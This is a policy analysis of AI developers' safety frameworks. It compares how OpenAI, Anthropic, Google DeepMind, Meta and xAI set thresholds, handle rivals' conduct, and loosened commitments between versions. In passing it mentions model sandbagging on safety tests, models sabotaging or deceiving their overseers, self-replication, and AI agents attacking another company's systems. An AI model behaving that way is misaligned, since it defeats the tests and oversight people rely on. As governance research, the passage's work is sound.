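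None of the developers set a numerical target for its safeguards, such as a promise that fewer than 1 percent of attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help will succeed. Most thresholds rest on terms such as "meaningful uplift", with no account of how much uplift is meaningful. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves AI is a partial exception. A model crosses it if it lets the company make a jump like the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. Someone with access to OpenAI's records could check whether this had happened.

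Executives usually make the final decision, including at Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made that decision. Only OpenAI and Naver scored well for giving a board committee a defined role in overseeing risk.

Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve developers did not mention internal auditors. More promised some outside review, but it often covered only security or was left to the developer's discretion. G42 promised an external audit every year. Anthropic promised a review roughly once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the company could pass with useless tests. No developer promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

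The frameworks are more precise about protecting a model from theft than about preventing its misuse. The highest score for security measures was 74 percent, compared with 40 percent for safeguards on what users can do. The researchers suggest that security teams could borrow from established cybersecurity practice. Members of Responsible Care similarly did better on accidents than on pollution.

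### Two less forgiving readings

Coggins and colleagues applied a different method to OpenAI's framework of April 2025. They borrowed the idea of an affordance, which in psychology and design means an action that an object makes possible or prevents for a particular user. They sorted the framework's clauses by strength, according to whether each one allows, encourages, discourages, requests, demands or refuses an action. In their scheme, only demands and refusals allow no workaround.

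They found that the framework requests tests for three kinds of danger but requires no tests. The only refusal in their tables is the rule that denies the Safety Advisory Group a "filibuster", which works against caution. They also checked the framework against a catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk and found that it gives low priority to testing for 21.

The finding that OpenAI's framework requires nothing of the company is less damning than it sounds. Hardly any voluntary policy could pass that test, because a company can always bypass a policy it wrote for itself. The framework's narrow coverage is not necessarily a fault either. Many of the 21 categories, such as unfair discrimination, are not the sudden mass harms it is meant to address, and OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for fairness and bias outside the framework.

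The authors also argue that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm. They infer this from OpenAI's decision to delete the Medium level, which the company said played no part in its work. By the authors' own definitions, "allows" would be more accurate than "encourages". Their account of the chief executive's power is more convincing because it rests on explicit clauses.

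In April 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a critique by Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer, who read five frameworks and wrote only for themselves. They used the December 2023 version of OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI replaced in April 2025, so their criticisms of OpenAI may not apply to its current rules.

They argue that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a user may later find a better way to draw the ability out, or the model may have hidden it. Yet the frameworks often treat test results as the truth about the model. To show this, they inserted the words they thought were missing from the frameworks. For example, where Google DeepMind wrote of models that pose risks of severe harm, they added "we assess to" before "pose."

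The insertion limits the promise of safeguards to models that the company assesses as dangerous. This makes the text more honest, but it also makes the promise easier to keep, because the company no longer breaks its word when its tests miss a dangerous ability, however poor those tests are.

The essay also points out a contradiction in Anthropic's March 2025 policy. Anthropic committed to making a compelling case that it was not overlooking any substantial threat, but it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. The essay argues that a danger can't be dismissed as small when it is poorly understood.

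Their remedy is for every developer to publish an estimate of the total risk it creates, the risk it is willing to accept, and the chance that its tests or safeguards will fail. They say a guess is better than nothing, and mention that NASA frequently publishes such figures. Publishing numbers would at least let others see when a company changes its mind. But people can easily mistake a guessed probability for a measured one and be reassured without good reason. They also ask that developers show how they reached each figure, and the proposal would work best with that requirement.

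### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers framework versions that came out too late for SaferAI's study. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3. It gave this evidence to seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. The experts graded the companies from A to F in six areas, including safety frameworks. They chose their own weights, and not all of them graded every area. The institute published the average grades, but the experts kept their individual grades confidential.

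| Developer | SaferAI score, 2025 texts | Index grade for safety framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The other four companies had no framework. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, partly because reviewers gave those two credit for having safety teams. A low grade in this area therefore doesn't depend only on what a framework says.

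The order is nearly the same as SaferAI's, but this is weak confirmation, because the institute took its indicators for this area from SaferAI and also used SaferAI's evidence. Only the experts' judgment of that evidence was independent. It was more favorable than the percentages, at least for Anthropic, whose framework the experts considered the most detailed.

The Future of Life Institute concluded that the companies were publishing fuller frameworks with "weak teeth", meaning that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide. The reviewers objected that OpenAI's leaders can override their advisers, that Meta gives its board no power over releases, and that xAI does not name anyone who decides. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release against executives' wishes.

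### One clause, word by word

A clause in OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets out what the company may do, and under what conditions, if a rival reaches a dangerous capability first. Coggins and colleagues reprint most of it. The wording may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company planned to revise its rules after its AI agents attacked another company's systems.

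OpenAI's framework has a clause that applies when another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability in one of the areas OpenAI tracks. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it "could adjust" the safeguards it requires in that area.

As with OpenAI's other safety decisions, "we" in practice means the chief executive or a designee. The board may reverse a decision "where necessary", so it can stop a release, but nothing obliges it to. Coggins and colleagues add that the chief executive helps to lead the board's safety committee. But their evidence is OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee, which does not show who sat on it when the new framework came out.

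The clause specifies no method for gathering evidence, though "rigorously" sounds strict. OpenAI might rely on the rival's published test results, a government institute's tests, or its own experiments with the rival's product. "Could" makes the adjustment optional, and "accordingly" suggests that it should be proportionate to what the rival has done, but the clause gives no measure.

The clause requires OpenAI to "assess" that the change does not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to acknowledge the change publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support the claim that they are. The clause sets no deadline for any of this and does not specify who should receive the information. The phrase "we are making the adjustment" implies that the announcement comes at the time of the change, but a paragraph in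 a system card on the day of release would probably satisfy the requirement.

The condition on overall risk is almost impossible to breach, because it requires only OpenAI's own assessment. The other conditions are firmer. If OpenAI quietly weakened its filter against biological weapons questions because a rival had a weaker one, and a former employee revealed this six months later, that would be a plain breach. It would also be a breach if OpenAI announced the change and independent testers then found its filter easier to defeat than the rival's.

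So OpenAI's wording does forbid some releases that a reader can describe in advance, and the claim that it permits anything is too strong. Compliance is still hard for outsiders to check. They would need a leak to discover an unannounced change, and they would have to test two companies' safeguards to verify the comparison. OpenAI could make the clause much easier to check by naming an outside body to confirm the rival's capability and by publishing the comparison before the change takes effect.

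### When a rival's conduct changes the rules

Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released something similar. That fairly describes what OpenAI's clause allows, but not the conditions it sets. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have also tied their rules to what competitors do, and none is known to have set conditions as strict as OpenAI's.

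Stelling and colleagues quote a clause from the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework. Anthropic wrote that if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because it would add little to the risk itself. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate, but it did not commit to staying more careful than the other developer.

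Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) included an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept in version 3.4 that July. The Future of Life Institute describes what remains of the company's pause commitment as a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do.

Google DeepMind added a provision on marginal risk in version 3.0 of its framework, in September 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company can now justify a deployment by showing that the model adds only marginally to the risk from competitors' models. The company also says it balances safety with innovation, but it gives no method for assessing marginal risk or striking that balance.

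Meta's 2025 framework differs in that the threshold itself includes a comparison with other companies' models. A model crosses the threshold only if it "would uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes that Meta lists. Once another company has released a model that can do the same, Meta's model no longer meets that condition, and nobody at Meta has to announce an exception or make a decision.

OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons avoids this problem because it compares a model with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that rivals' later releases cannot change.

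All these rules rest on a sensible idea. If a would-be attacker can get the same help from another company, one developer's restraint protects nobody and drives customers away. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, has pointed out that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the rules encourage a collective race to the bottom. A simple example shows when each side is right.

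### Three imaginary developers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sell equally capable models and each receive 1,000 dangerous requests a year. Left to itself, Alder would block 95 percent of them, Birch 90 percent and Cedar 80 percent. Suppose also that safeguards are expensive, so each developer weakens them as far as its framework permits.

If the frameworks let a developer match its weakest rival, Alder and Birch both drop to 80 percent and stay there. This is bad, but neither falls any further.

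A rule that limits only marginal risk can leave total risk without a limit. Suppose a developer's block rate may be up to five points below its weakest rival's, because that adds only a little to the existing danger. Cedar blocks 80 percent, so Alder drops to 75, Birch to 70, and Cedar to 65. After one more round they are at 60, 55 and 50. At every step, the developer could truthfully say that it had added only a little to the existing risk.

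| Rule (illustrative) | Alder blocks | Birch blocks | Cedar blocks | Dangerous requests answered, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its own standard | 95% | 90% | 80% | 350 |
| May match the weakest rival | 80% | 80% | 80% | 600 |
| May add a little risk (after two rounds) | 60% | 55% | 50% | 1,350 |
| Must stay above the weakest rival | 81% | 81% | 80% | 580 |
| Alder and Birch also never go below 85% | 85% | 85% | 80% | 500 |

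OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than the rival corresponds to the fourth row. It stops the downward spiral because no company can use the clause to become the least protective. But the least careful company still determines how far the others can lower their safeguards. If Cedar fell to 50 percent for reasons of its own, Alder and Birch could follow it to 51.

A fixed minimum prevents this, as the last row shows. A comparison with a fixed date, like OpenAI's use of 2021, would also prevent it. Alternatively, each developer could be required to judge the combined risk from all the companies, including how the others are likely to respond, instead of its own small addition. OpenAI's condition on overall risk comes close to this, but it would need an outside judge. Developers should also have to restore their safeguards when the rival improves, because otherwise a temporary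 lapse by one company could permanently lower the others' standards.

The example assumes that dangerous requests are spread evenly across the three companies. But a determined attacker might try all three and end up with Cedar regardless of the others' standards. Alder's high standard would then achieve very little, and the argument for letting Alder adjust it would be much stronger. That argument weakens again if Alder's model is more capable than Cedar's, because the attacker could then get something from Alder that he could not get elsewhere. Whether a competitor clause does harm therefore depends on how the models' capabilities compare, and in most of these frameworks the developer that wants to use the clause makes that comparison.

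### Whether young science excuses loose wording

Developers can reply that nobody yet knows how to measure these risks, so precise rules would often be wrong. A company that committed to specific tests two years ago might have to keep running tests that are now useless. Strict rules can also tempt a company to avoid declaring that a threshold has been reached, a danger that GovAI lists among Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy.

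SaferAI's figures fit this reply on risk analysis but not on governance. On risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds and deciding how much risk is acceptable, even the composite of best practices scored only 39 percent, and the median was 17 percent. Nobody in the industry does this well, as one would expect if the methods do not exist yet. On governance, the composite scored 75 percent and the median was only 20 percent. Good governance practices exist, many of them long familiar in banking and nuclear power, but most developers have not adopted them.

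The reply therefore justifies much of the vagueness about thresholds, but not the lack of internal auditors or of a named person with the authority to stop a release. It also doesn't justify using "may" in a promise to halt, because a developer that is unsure where the danger begins can still commit to stopping if it concludes that the danger has arrived.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that a framework can serve two purposes, which call for different wording. One is internal learning, where a company writes down how it currently handles a risk so that its staff can follow the method, find its faults and improve it. Terms like "may" and "as appropriate" are often fine for this. The other is accountability to outsiders, who need to know what the company will do, by when, and how to tell if it hasn't. The researchers conclude that the existing frameworks are better suited to learning.

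That finding alone does not make the frameworks theater, but it is a problem when a company presents a working document to the public or lawmakers as a guarantee.

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to write separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on reporting incidents to outsiders, responsibility for managing risk, and how the company approves changes to the text. It also covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework no longer tracks. Separate documents could suit the two purposes better than one, provided that the document for regulators is the more demanding. Anthropic's was not, at least at first. Stelling and colleagues scored the Responsible Scaling Policy instead of the compliance document of December 2025 because they found the voluntary policy more comprehensive.

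## Commitments loosened between versions, and how openly

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all rewritten their frameworks, usually weakening some commitments while strengthening others. A reader can check whether a developer loosened a commitment quietly by comparing the old and new texts and seeing whether the developer's own list of changes mentions the difference. OpenAI's April 2025 revision is a good test case because both texts are public and the newer one includes a change log of twelve items.

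### The cuts that OpenAI listed

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI graded models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, the ability to act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It graded each model both without and with safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if its grade with safeguards was Medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that grade was High or lower.

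OpenAI's 2025 framework left out persuasion. In 2023, OpenAI defined Critical persuasion as the power to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and described it as a weapon for controlling nation-states. OpenAI said in the change log and a longer note that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and by investigating misuse.

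That explanation works for the lower grades, because election officials and websites can do something about cheap political articles. It works badly for the Critical grade, because a society has little defence against a system that can talk almost anyone into almost anything. Such a system may never exist, but if it did, it could plainly cause severe harm.

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had already reached Medium in persuasion. Medium was the highest grade at which the old rule allowed a release, so a model graded High would have needed safeguards that brought the risk back down. There is no evidence that a model was about to reach High, but OpenAI removed the persuasion category when its models were one grade below it.

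In May 2026, OpenAI returned to a related danger, harmful manipulation, in its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) said the document explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. OpenAI therefore seems to have included harmful manipulation more because of the law than because it changed its mind about persuasion.

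OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons into a new group of "Research Categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. It reasoned that the information needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so nobody can properly test a model's knowledge of it outside a classified setting. This is a good reason, and OpenAI said it would prioritize nuclear risks in its research and consult American security officials.

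OpenAI moved a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help into the same group, which was closer to a demotion than the addition Axios reported. Under the 2023 text, a model that could sustain and copy itself in the outside world with minimal instruction counted as Critical, and OpenAI could not develop it further without enough safeguards to lower that grade. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI plans to respond by making self-replication a tracked category, which it more or less already was. OpenAI disclosed the move and said its account of the danger was not yet mature enough for a threshold, so the loosening was open, though a casual reader could mistake it for a tightening.

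OpenAI also cut safety drills, which its advisers were to call for at least once a year. The drills would have rehearsed emergencies and tested how the company would hold up under "the pressures of our business or our culture". According to the change log, OpenAI is shifting its attention to continuous red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model or its protections to find weaknesses. Red-teaming is valuable, but it doesn't show whether a manager would stop a profitable launch.

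The change to the rule for releasing models got the most attention. Fortune contrasted OpenAI's earlier refusal to release anything above "medium risk" with its new willingness to release "high risk" models once it had reduced the dangers. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because the old rule also allowed OpenAI to release a model with High abilities if safeguards brought its risk grade down to Medium.

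The main change was in how OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are good enough. In 2023 it planned to repeat its ability tests on the protected model. OpenAI calls this approach flawed in its change log, which seems right, because a model trained to refuse weapons questions will score badly on a weapons test even if a simple trick can get around the refusal. Under the 2025 framework, staff write a Safeguards Report on each protection and how well it works, which is a better method. But OpenAI also gave up its fixed ceiling, and its advisers and executives now judge whether the risk has been "sufficiently minimized". OpenAI also said that the Medium level had played no part in its work, which is odd because Medium had been the limit for every release.

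The clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model was also new in 2025, and OpenAI listed it.

### The cuts that it did not list

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. Fine-tuning a model on weapons research may bring out abilities that ordinary prompts would not. In 2023 OpenAI promised to fine-tune models for particular kinds of misuse and test them without safeguards. In 2025 it promised to match its tests to the access users would have, for example by fine-tuning a model before publishing its weights. For other models, it would test a version that rarely refuses, using the best available tools.

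One argument for the narrower rule is that customers who can only type prompts can't fine-tune the model. If OpenAI later lets them, the 2025 framework calls for a new assessment where the old one no longer fits. But a thief who steals the weights can fine-tune them whatever OpenAI intended. OpenAI made neither argument in the change log. It described this revision there as "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities, without disclosing in that item that it had withdrawn a promise.

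Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the change and accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests are necessary. He thought it better to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it, but CyberScoop quotes him as saying, "I'd like OpenAI to be clearer about having backed off this previous commitment".

Several other provisions disappeared without a mention:

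- In 2023 OpenAI said it would test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. In 2025 it promised tests before deployment, and earlier ones if its forecasts justified them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the new automated tests as supporting "more frequent testing", which may be true, but the fixed trigger is gone.
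- Independent outsiders were to audit the test results, at a frequency that OpenAI would choose. They now test models or safeguards if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.
- The board was to receive monthly reports, and relevant documents "without needing to proactively ask". The 2025 text gives a board committee "visibility into processes" and lets it ask for reports.
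- A model that let an expert create a new biological or chemical threat used to count as High. OpenAI had explained that even a weak new threat was an early sign of catastrophic ones to come. The 2025 version of High covers only help for novices with known threats, and an expert's new threat counts only at Critical, if it is highly dangerous.

In the same revision, which it described as "targeted improvements", OpenAI weakened its commitments to outside audits, reports to the board and tests on a fixed trigger. All three limit how much depends on the judgment of the people who want to release a model. Each cut is small, and the old text also left OpenAI some discretion. Its example about outside audits, for instance, included the condition that OpenAI could find qualified auditors.

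A change missing from a change log does not prove that anyone meant to hide it. OpenAI also left out a change that made its rules stricter. In 2023 a model reached Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". In 2025 OpenAI replaced that phrase with "many hardened real-world critical systems", so the stricter rule makes Critical easier to reach.

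That change may have mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the model in terms close to the 2025 wording, as able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short because it could not break into everything. That argument might have failed, since both versions contain an alternative test based on novel attack strategies. But if OpenAI had been choosing which changes to list in order to look good, it would surely have listed this one, so some of the omissions probably come from a careless summary.

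OpenAI published the revision on April 15, 2025, and released its o3 and o4-mini models the next day. OpenAI said that even its most advanced models were not yet capable of posing severe risks. If so, the new rule for dangerous models made no difference to that release. The earlier promise to test fine-tuned versions did apply, because it covered all of OpenAI's models. If OpenAI did not run those tests on o3, the release would have breached the old text.

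### What OpenAI added

The same revision also made real additions. In the 2023 text, OpenAI dealt with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, mostly in one sentence about Critical models. Once a model reaches High in cybersecurity, the 2025 text requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. It also covers AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are a substantial advance.

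The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the framework's attention to internal use a great improvement. But it objected that the framework committed OpenAI to little, because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked.

OpenAI also began to study sandbagging, where a model performs worse on a safety test than it could, and a model's ability to sabotage or deceive the people and systems that oversee it. Either ability could undermine the rest of the framework. If a model sandbags, OpenAI says it may overcome this with better testing or assume a conservative upper limit on what the model can do. This partly answers the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's complaint that developers assume test results are accurate.

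The new text also has more on disclosure. OpenAI promises that with each major release it will publish the scope of its tests, the results in each tracked area and its reasons for going ahead, although it may redact or summarize them.

Some of the changes came from other companies. OpenAI notes that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. The reports make it harder to approve a release without scrutiny. Meta's influence is harder to judge, since OpenAI used the criteria to remove persuasion from the dangers it tracks. Developers can evidently adopt exemptions from one another's frameworks as easily as precautions.

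### Anthropic's promise about the next level

Anthropic promised in its first policy, in September 2023, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The promise guarded against the foreseeable temptation to write lenient rules for the next level once the company already had a model close to it.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having defined ASL-4. Less than two months earlier, it had dropped its promise to define ASL-4 before such a release. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported this on the day of the release in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. On its version-history page, Anthropic had described a commitment it added in the same revision but had not pointed out the one it removed.

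Lovely later updated his article to acknowledge that the page linked to a marked-up copy of the policy that discussed the change, so "quietly" is a little strong. Anthropic disclosed the change, but where only a determined reader would find it, and a customer who checked the summary would have got the wrong idea.

The timing looks worse than the disclosure. If the promise had stayed in force, Anthropic would have had to define ASL-4, delay the model or publicly break its word. Revising the promise first let it avoid all three, as in the worked example of a developer that can change its promises at will. The deletion is more surprising because keeping the promise required only writing a standard, not halting development. Perhaps Anthropic found that it could not yet write a sensible standard for models so far ahead of its own. If so, the natural revision would have been to set a later deadline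 and explain what had proved difficult.

According to Lovely, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the month it first had to meet that standard. A company in that position knows which requirements it is struggling to meet, and may also have learned which ones do little good. Outsiders can't tell which reason led to the change, so the company needs to show that the requirements it loosened did little good.

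### xAI and Google DeepMind

xAI's first draft, from February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, as Gallagher recounts, and the fuller version appeared in August, six months after the company's own deadline. It was more specific in one important respect. xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty, and anyone with access to the model can run that test.

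But xAI weakened its commitment to shut down a dangerous system. In February it wrote that it "would" do so if the system made a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely. In August it changed "would" to "may". The August version was a good deal longer, so a reader who compared the two by level of detail would have missed the change. xAI released a new coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, a week later.

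Google DeepMind's version 3.0, from September 2025, replaced version 2.0 after only seven months. It introduced the provision on marginal risk, but it also added a capability level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion, and extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses. The disagreement over manipulation somewhat weakens OpenAI's explanation, because if a close rival thinks it can set a threshold for the danger, a safety framework can probably cover it.

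### Promises to stop

OpenAI's commitment to stop became both clearer and weaker. In 2023 the company wrote that it would continue to improve the abilities of a Critical model only if it could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe. In 2025 it wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Taken literally, that halt ends when OpenAI has written the standard. Another passage requires the safeguards to be sufficient during development, so a written standard alone should not be enough. But the 2025 clause on rivals applies to Critical models as well as High ones, and the 2023 text had no such exception.

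The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index accused AI companies of "moving the goalposts". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, they concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. The article adds that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

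Their verdict covers different kinds of cases. Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment outright in 2026. OpenAI introduced the word "halt" in 2025 but added an exception in the same revision. Google DeepMind's provision on marginal risk loosens the decision to deploy a model but keeps the thresholds. Meta's threshold depends on rivals' models, so the company may never reach the point at which it promised to stop. In each case, the company's duty to stop now depends more on what its competitors do.

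### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified any safeguards for Critical models, but it wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any model reached that level. This was a reasonable way to handle a distant danger, as long as the update came before such a model.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) said that the company needed an approach that went beyond its current framework and would "evolve" the document to cover training as well as deployment. Axios reported that the rewriting was already under way. But OpenAI's September 1 announcement confirming Astra's Critical status still linked to the April 2025 framework.

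OpenAI's later statements describe parts of a new system. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", but did not make clear whether this would replace the Preparedness Framework or operate alongside it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's sandboxes, monitoring and other protections. The newest entries on OpenAI's *Safety* news page that month included a tool for stopping AI workloads and a new cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber.

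OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by mid-November 2026, so the April 2025 version still seems to be in force more than two months after the first Critical designation. OpenAI had written only that it expected to make the update, so it did not break a promise. But that expectation was the main reason not to worry about a level with no specified safeguards.

During the delay, in August, OpenAI announced measures stricter than anything in the framework. For example, if a monitoring alarm suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is clearer than most in the framework. But it is in a blog post, so if OpenAI relaxed the limit to two hours, critics would have no new version number or change log to check. Until OpenAI puts such rules into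 the framework, it can loosen them more quietly than it loosened anything in 2025.

### Learning or retreat

Developers reply that their frameworks are living documents. OpenAI used the phrase in 2023 and again in 2025, when it added that it expected to keep updating the text as it learned more. This is a reasonable defense, since a company should stop relying on a test that it finds doesn't work. OpenAI also called its thresholds "speculative" in 2023 and said it would refine them, so nobody could fairly demand that it keep them all.

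But the reply doesn't justify every change developers use it to defend. Research on AI models may well show that a threshold is in the wrong place. It is much less likely to show that a board needs fewer reports, or that independent auditors should check the results only when the company feels the need. OpenAI would need a different defence for changes like these, perhaps that the work cost too much or slowed the company down, and it gave none.

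A developer's explanation for a change is also more convincing when the developer names a fault that others can examine. OpenAI did this when it criticized repeating ability tests on a protected model. Any engineer can see why that method misleads, and the company replaced it with a more thorough one. Its explanation for nuclear weapons also meets this standard. Its explanation for persuasion is weaker, because OpenAI wrote a new definition of the dangers it would track and then found that persuasion did not fit it. OpenAI gave no reason for the change on fine-tuned models, so outsiders can't tell whether it made that decision carefully or for convenience.

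The timing of a revision is some evidence that a company loosened a rule to allow a launch, but weaker evidence than critics suggest. Leading developers release models so often that almost any revision will fall near a launch. A better test is whether the company would have broken the old rule by going ahead. Anthropic would have broken its promise about ASL-4, but there is no sign that OpenAI would have broken the persuasion rule it revised in April 2025.

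One might also expect a company that is honestly learning to find that some of its commitments were too strict and others too loose. The table below shows twelve provisions that OpenAI loosened in 2025, half of which it had listed, and four that it tightened. The totals depend on how finely the provisions are divided, and a single addition, such as safeguards for internal use, may matter as much as several of the cuts. Still, the unlisted loosenings cluster around testing, outside checks and oversight, where one would not expect new science to support loosening.

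OpenAI's 2023 framework required anyone proposing a change to it to set out the new wording and summarize the evidence for and against it. The proposal then went to the Safety Advisory Group, and after that to the company's leaders. The 2025 version keeps the review but no longer requires the evidence, and OpenAI didn't list this in the change log. If OpenAI had published those summaries, outsiders could have read why it stopped testing fine-tuned versions and judged whether the reason was good.

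A developer could go further and state in advance what would justify loosening a rule. Suppose OpenAI had written in 2023 that it would drop the fine-tuned tests if they failed to change a model's grade in five consecutive releases. Anyone could then check whether it had met that condition or had retreated early by dropping the tests after only two. This would not work for every rule, because developers can't predict every discovery that might justify a change. But it would at least prevent a company from choosing its justification after a rule has become inconvenient.

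All the OpenAI changes below date from April 15, 2025, the day before it released o3.

| Provision | Earlier text | Later text | Direction | Did the developer disclose the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: persuasion | Tracked, with thresholds | Outside the framework | Looser | Listed and explained |
| OpenAI: nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, with thresholds | Research only | Looser | Listed and explained |
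| OpenAI: self-replication | Counts as Critical | Research only | Looser | Listed and explained |
| OpenAI: safety drills | At least yearly | Dropped | Looser | Listed and explained |
| OpenAI: rivals' conduct | No exception | May adjust safeguards, on conditions | Looser | Listed and explained |
| OpenAI: release rule | Medium or lower with safeguards | Risk "sufficiently minimized" | Looser, with a better method | Listed and explained |
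| OpenAI: fine-tuned versions | Tests for all models | Tests depend on users' access | Looser | Presented as "more detail" |
| OpenAI: tests during training | Fixed trigger when compute doubles | When forecasts justify them | Looser | No |
| OpenAI: outside checks of results | Independent audits | When OpenAI sees a need | Looser | No |
| OpenAI: reports to the board | Monthly, without asking | On request | Looser | No |
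| OpenAI: High biological threshold | Includes experts' new threats | Novices and known threats only | Looser | No |
| OpenAI: changing the framework | Evidence for and against | Review only | Looser | No |
| OpenAI: Critical cyber threshold | "All software projects" | "Many hardened" critical systems | Tighter | No |
| OpenAI: misalignment in internal use | Little beyond one sentence on Critical models | Safeguards from High in cybersecurity | Tighter | Only in general terms |
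| OpenAI: sandbagging and sabotage of oversight | No separate category | Research categories | Tighter | Listed and explained |
| OpenAI: Safeguards Reports | None | Required for dangerous models | Tighter | Listed and explained |
| Anthropic: ASL-4 (under two months before Claude Opus 4) | Define it by the time of ASL-3 | Promise removed | Looser | Only in a marked-up copy |
| xAI: shutting down a dangerous system (a week before Grok Code Fast 1) | "Would" | "May" | Looser | Full version replaced a draft |
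| xAI: honesty test (same version) | Placeholder draft | No release above 50 percent lying | Tighter | Full version replaced a draft |

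## Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment in 2026

Anthropic had promised to stop if its safeguards were not ready, and no developer had made a firmer commitment. It withdrew the promise on February 24, 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published its reasons at the time, and by November there was evidence of how well the replacement had worked.

### The promise and its exceptions

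In October 2024, Anthropic described its policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. It said it had made that commitment in the policy's first version, from September 2023. The commitment implied a pause, though the sentence did not use that word, because Anthropic could neither train nor deploy such a model without those safeguards.

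Both versions had an exception, which GovAI quotes. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a situation where a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI itself would help in the defence.

The exception Anthropic adopted in October 2024 was much broader. It no longer required an emergency or a malicious actor, so Anthropic's promise to stop would not apply if an ordinary competitor also reached a threshold with weaker safeguards. Anthropic put this exception in a footnote and kept a similar clause in its May 2025 version.

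### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards, with an exception for careless rivals | Delay required in two situations, both defined by what rivals do |
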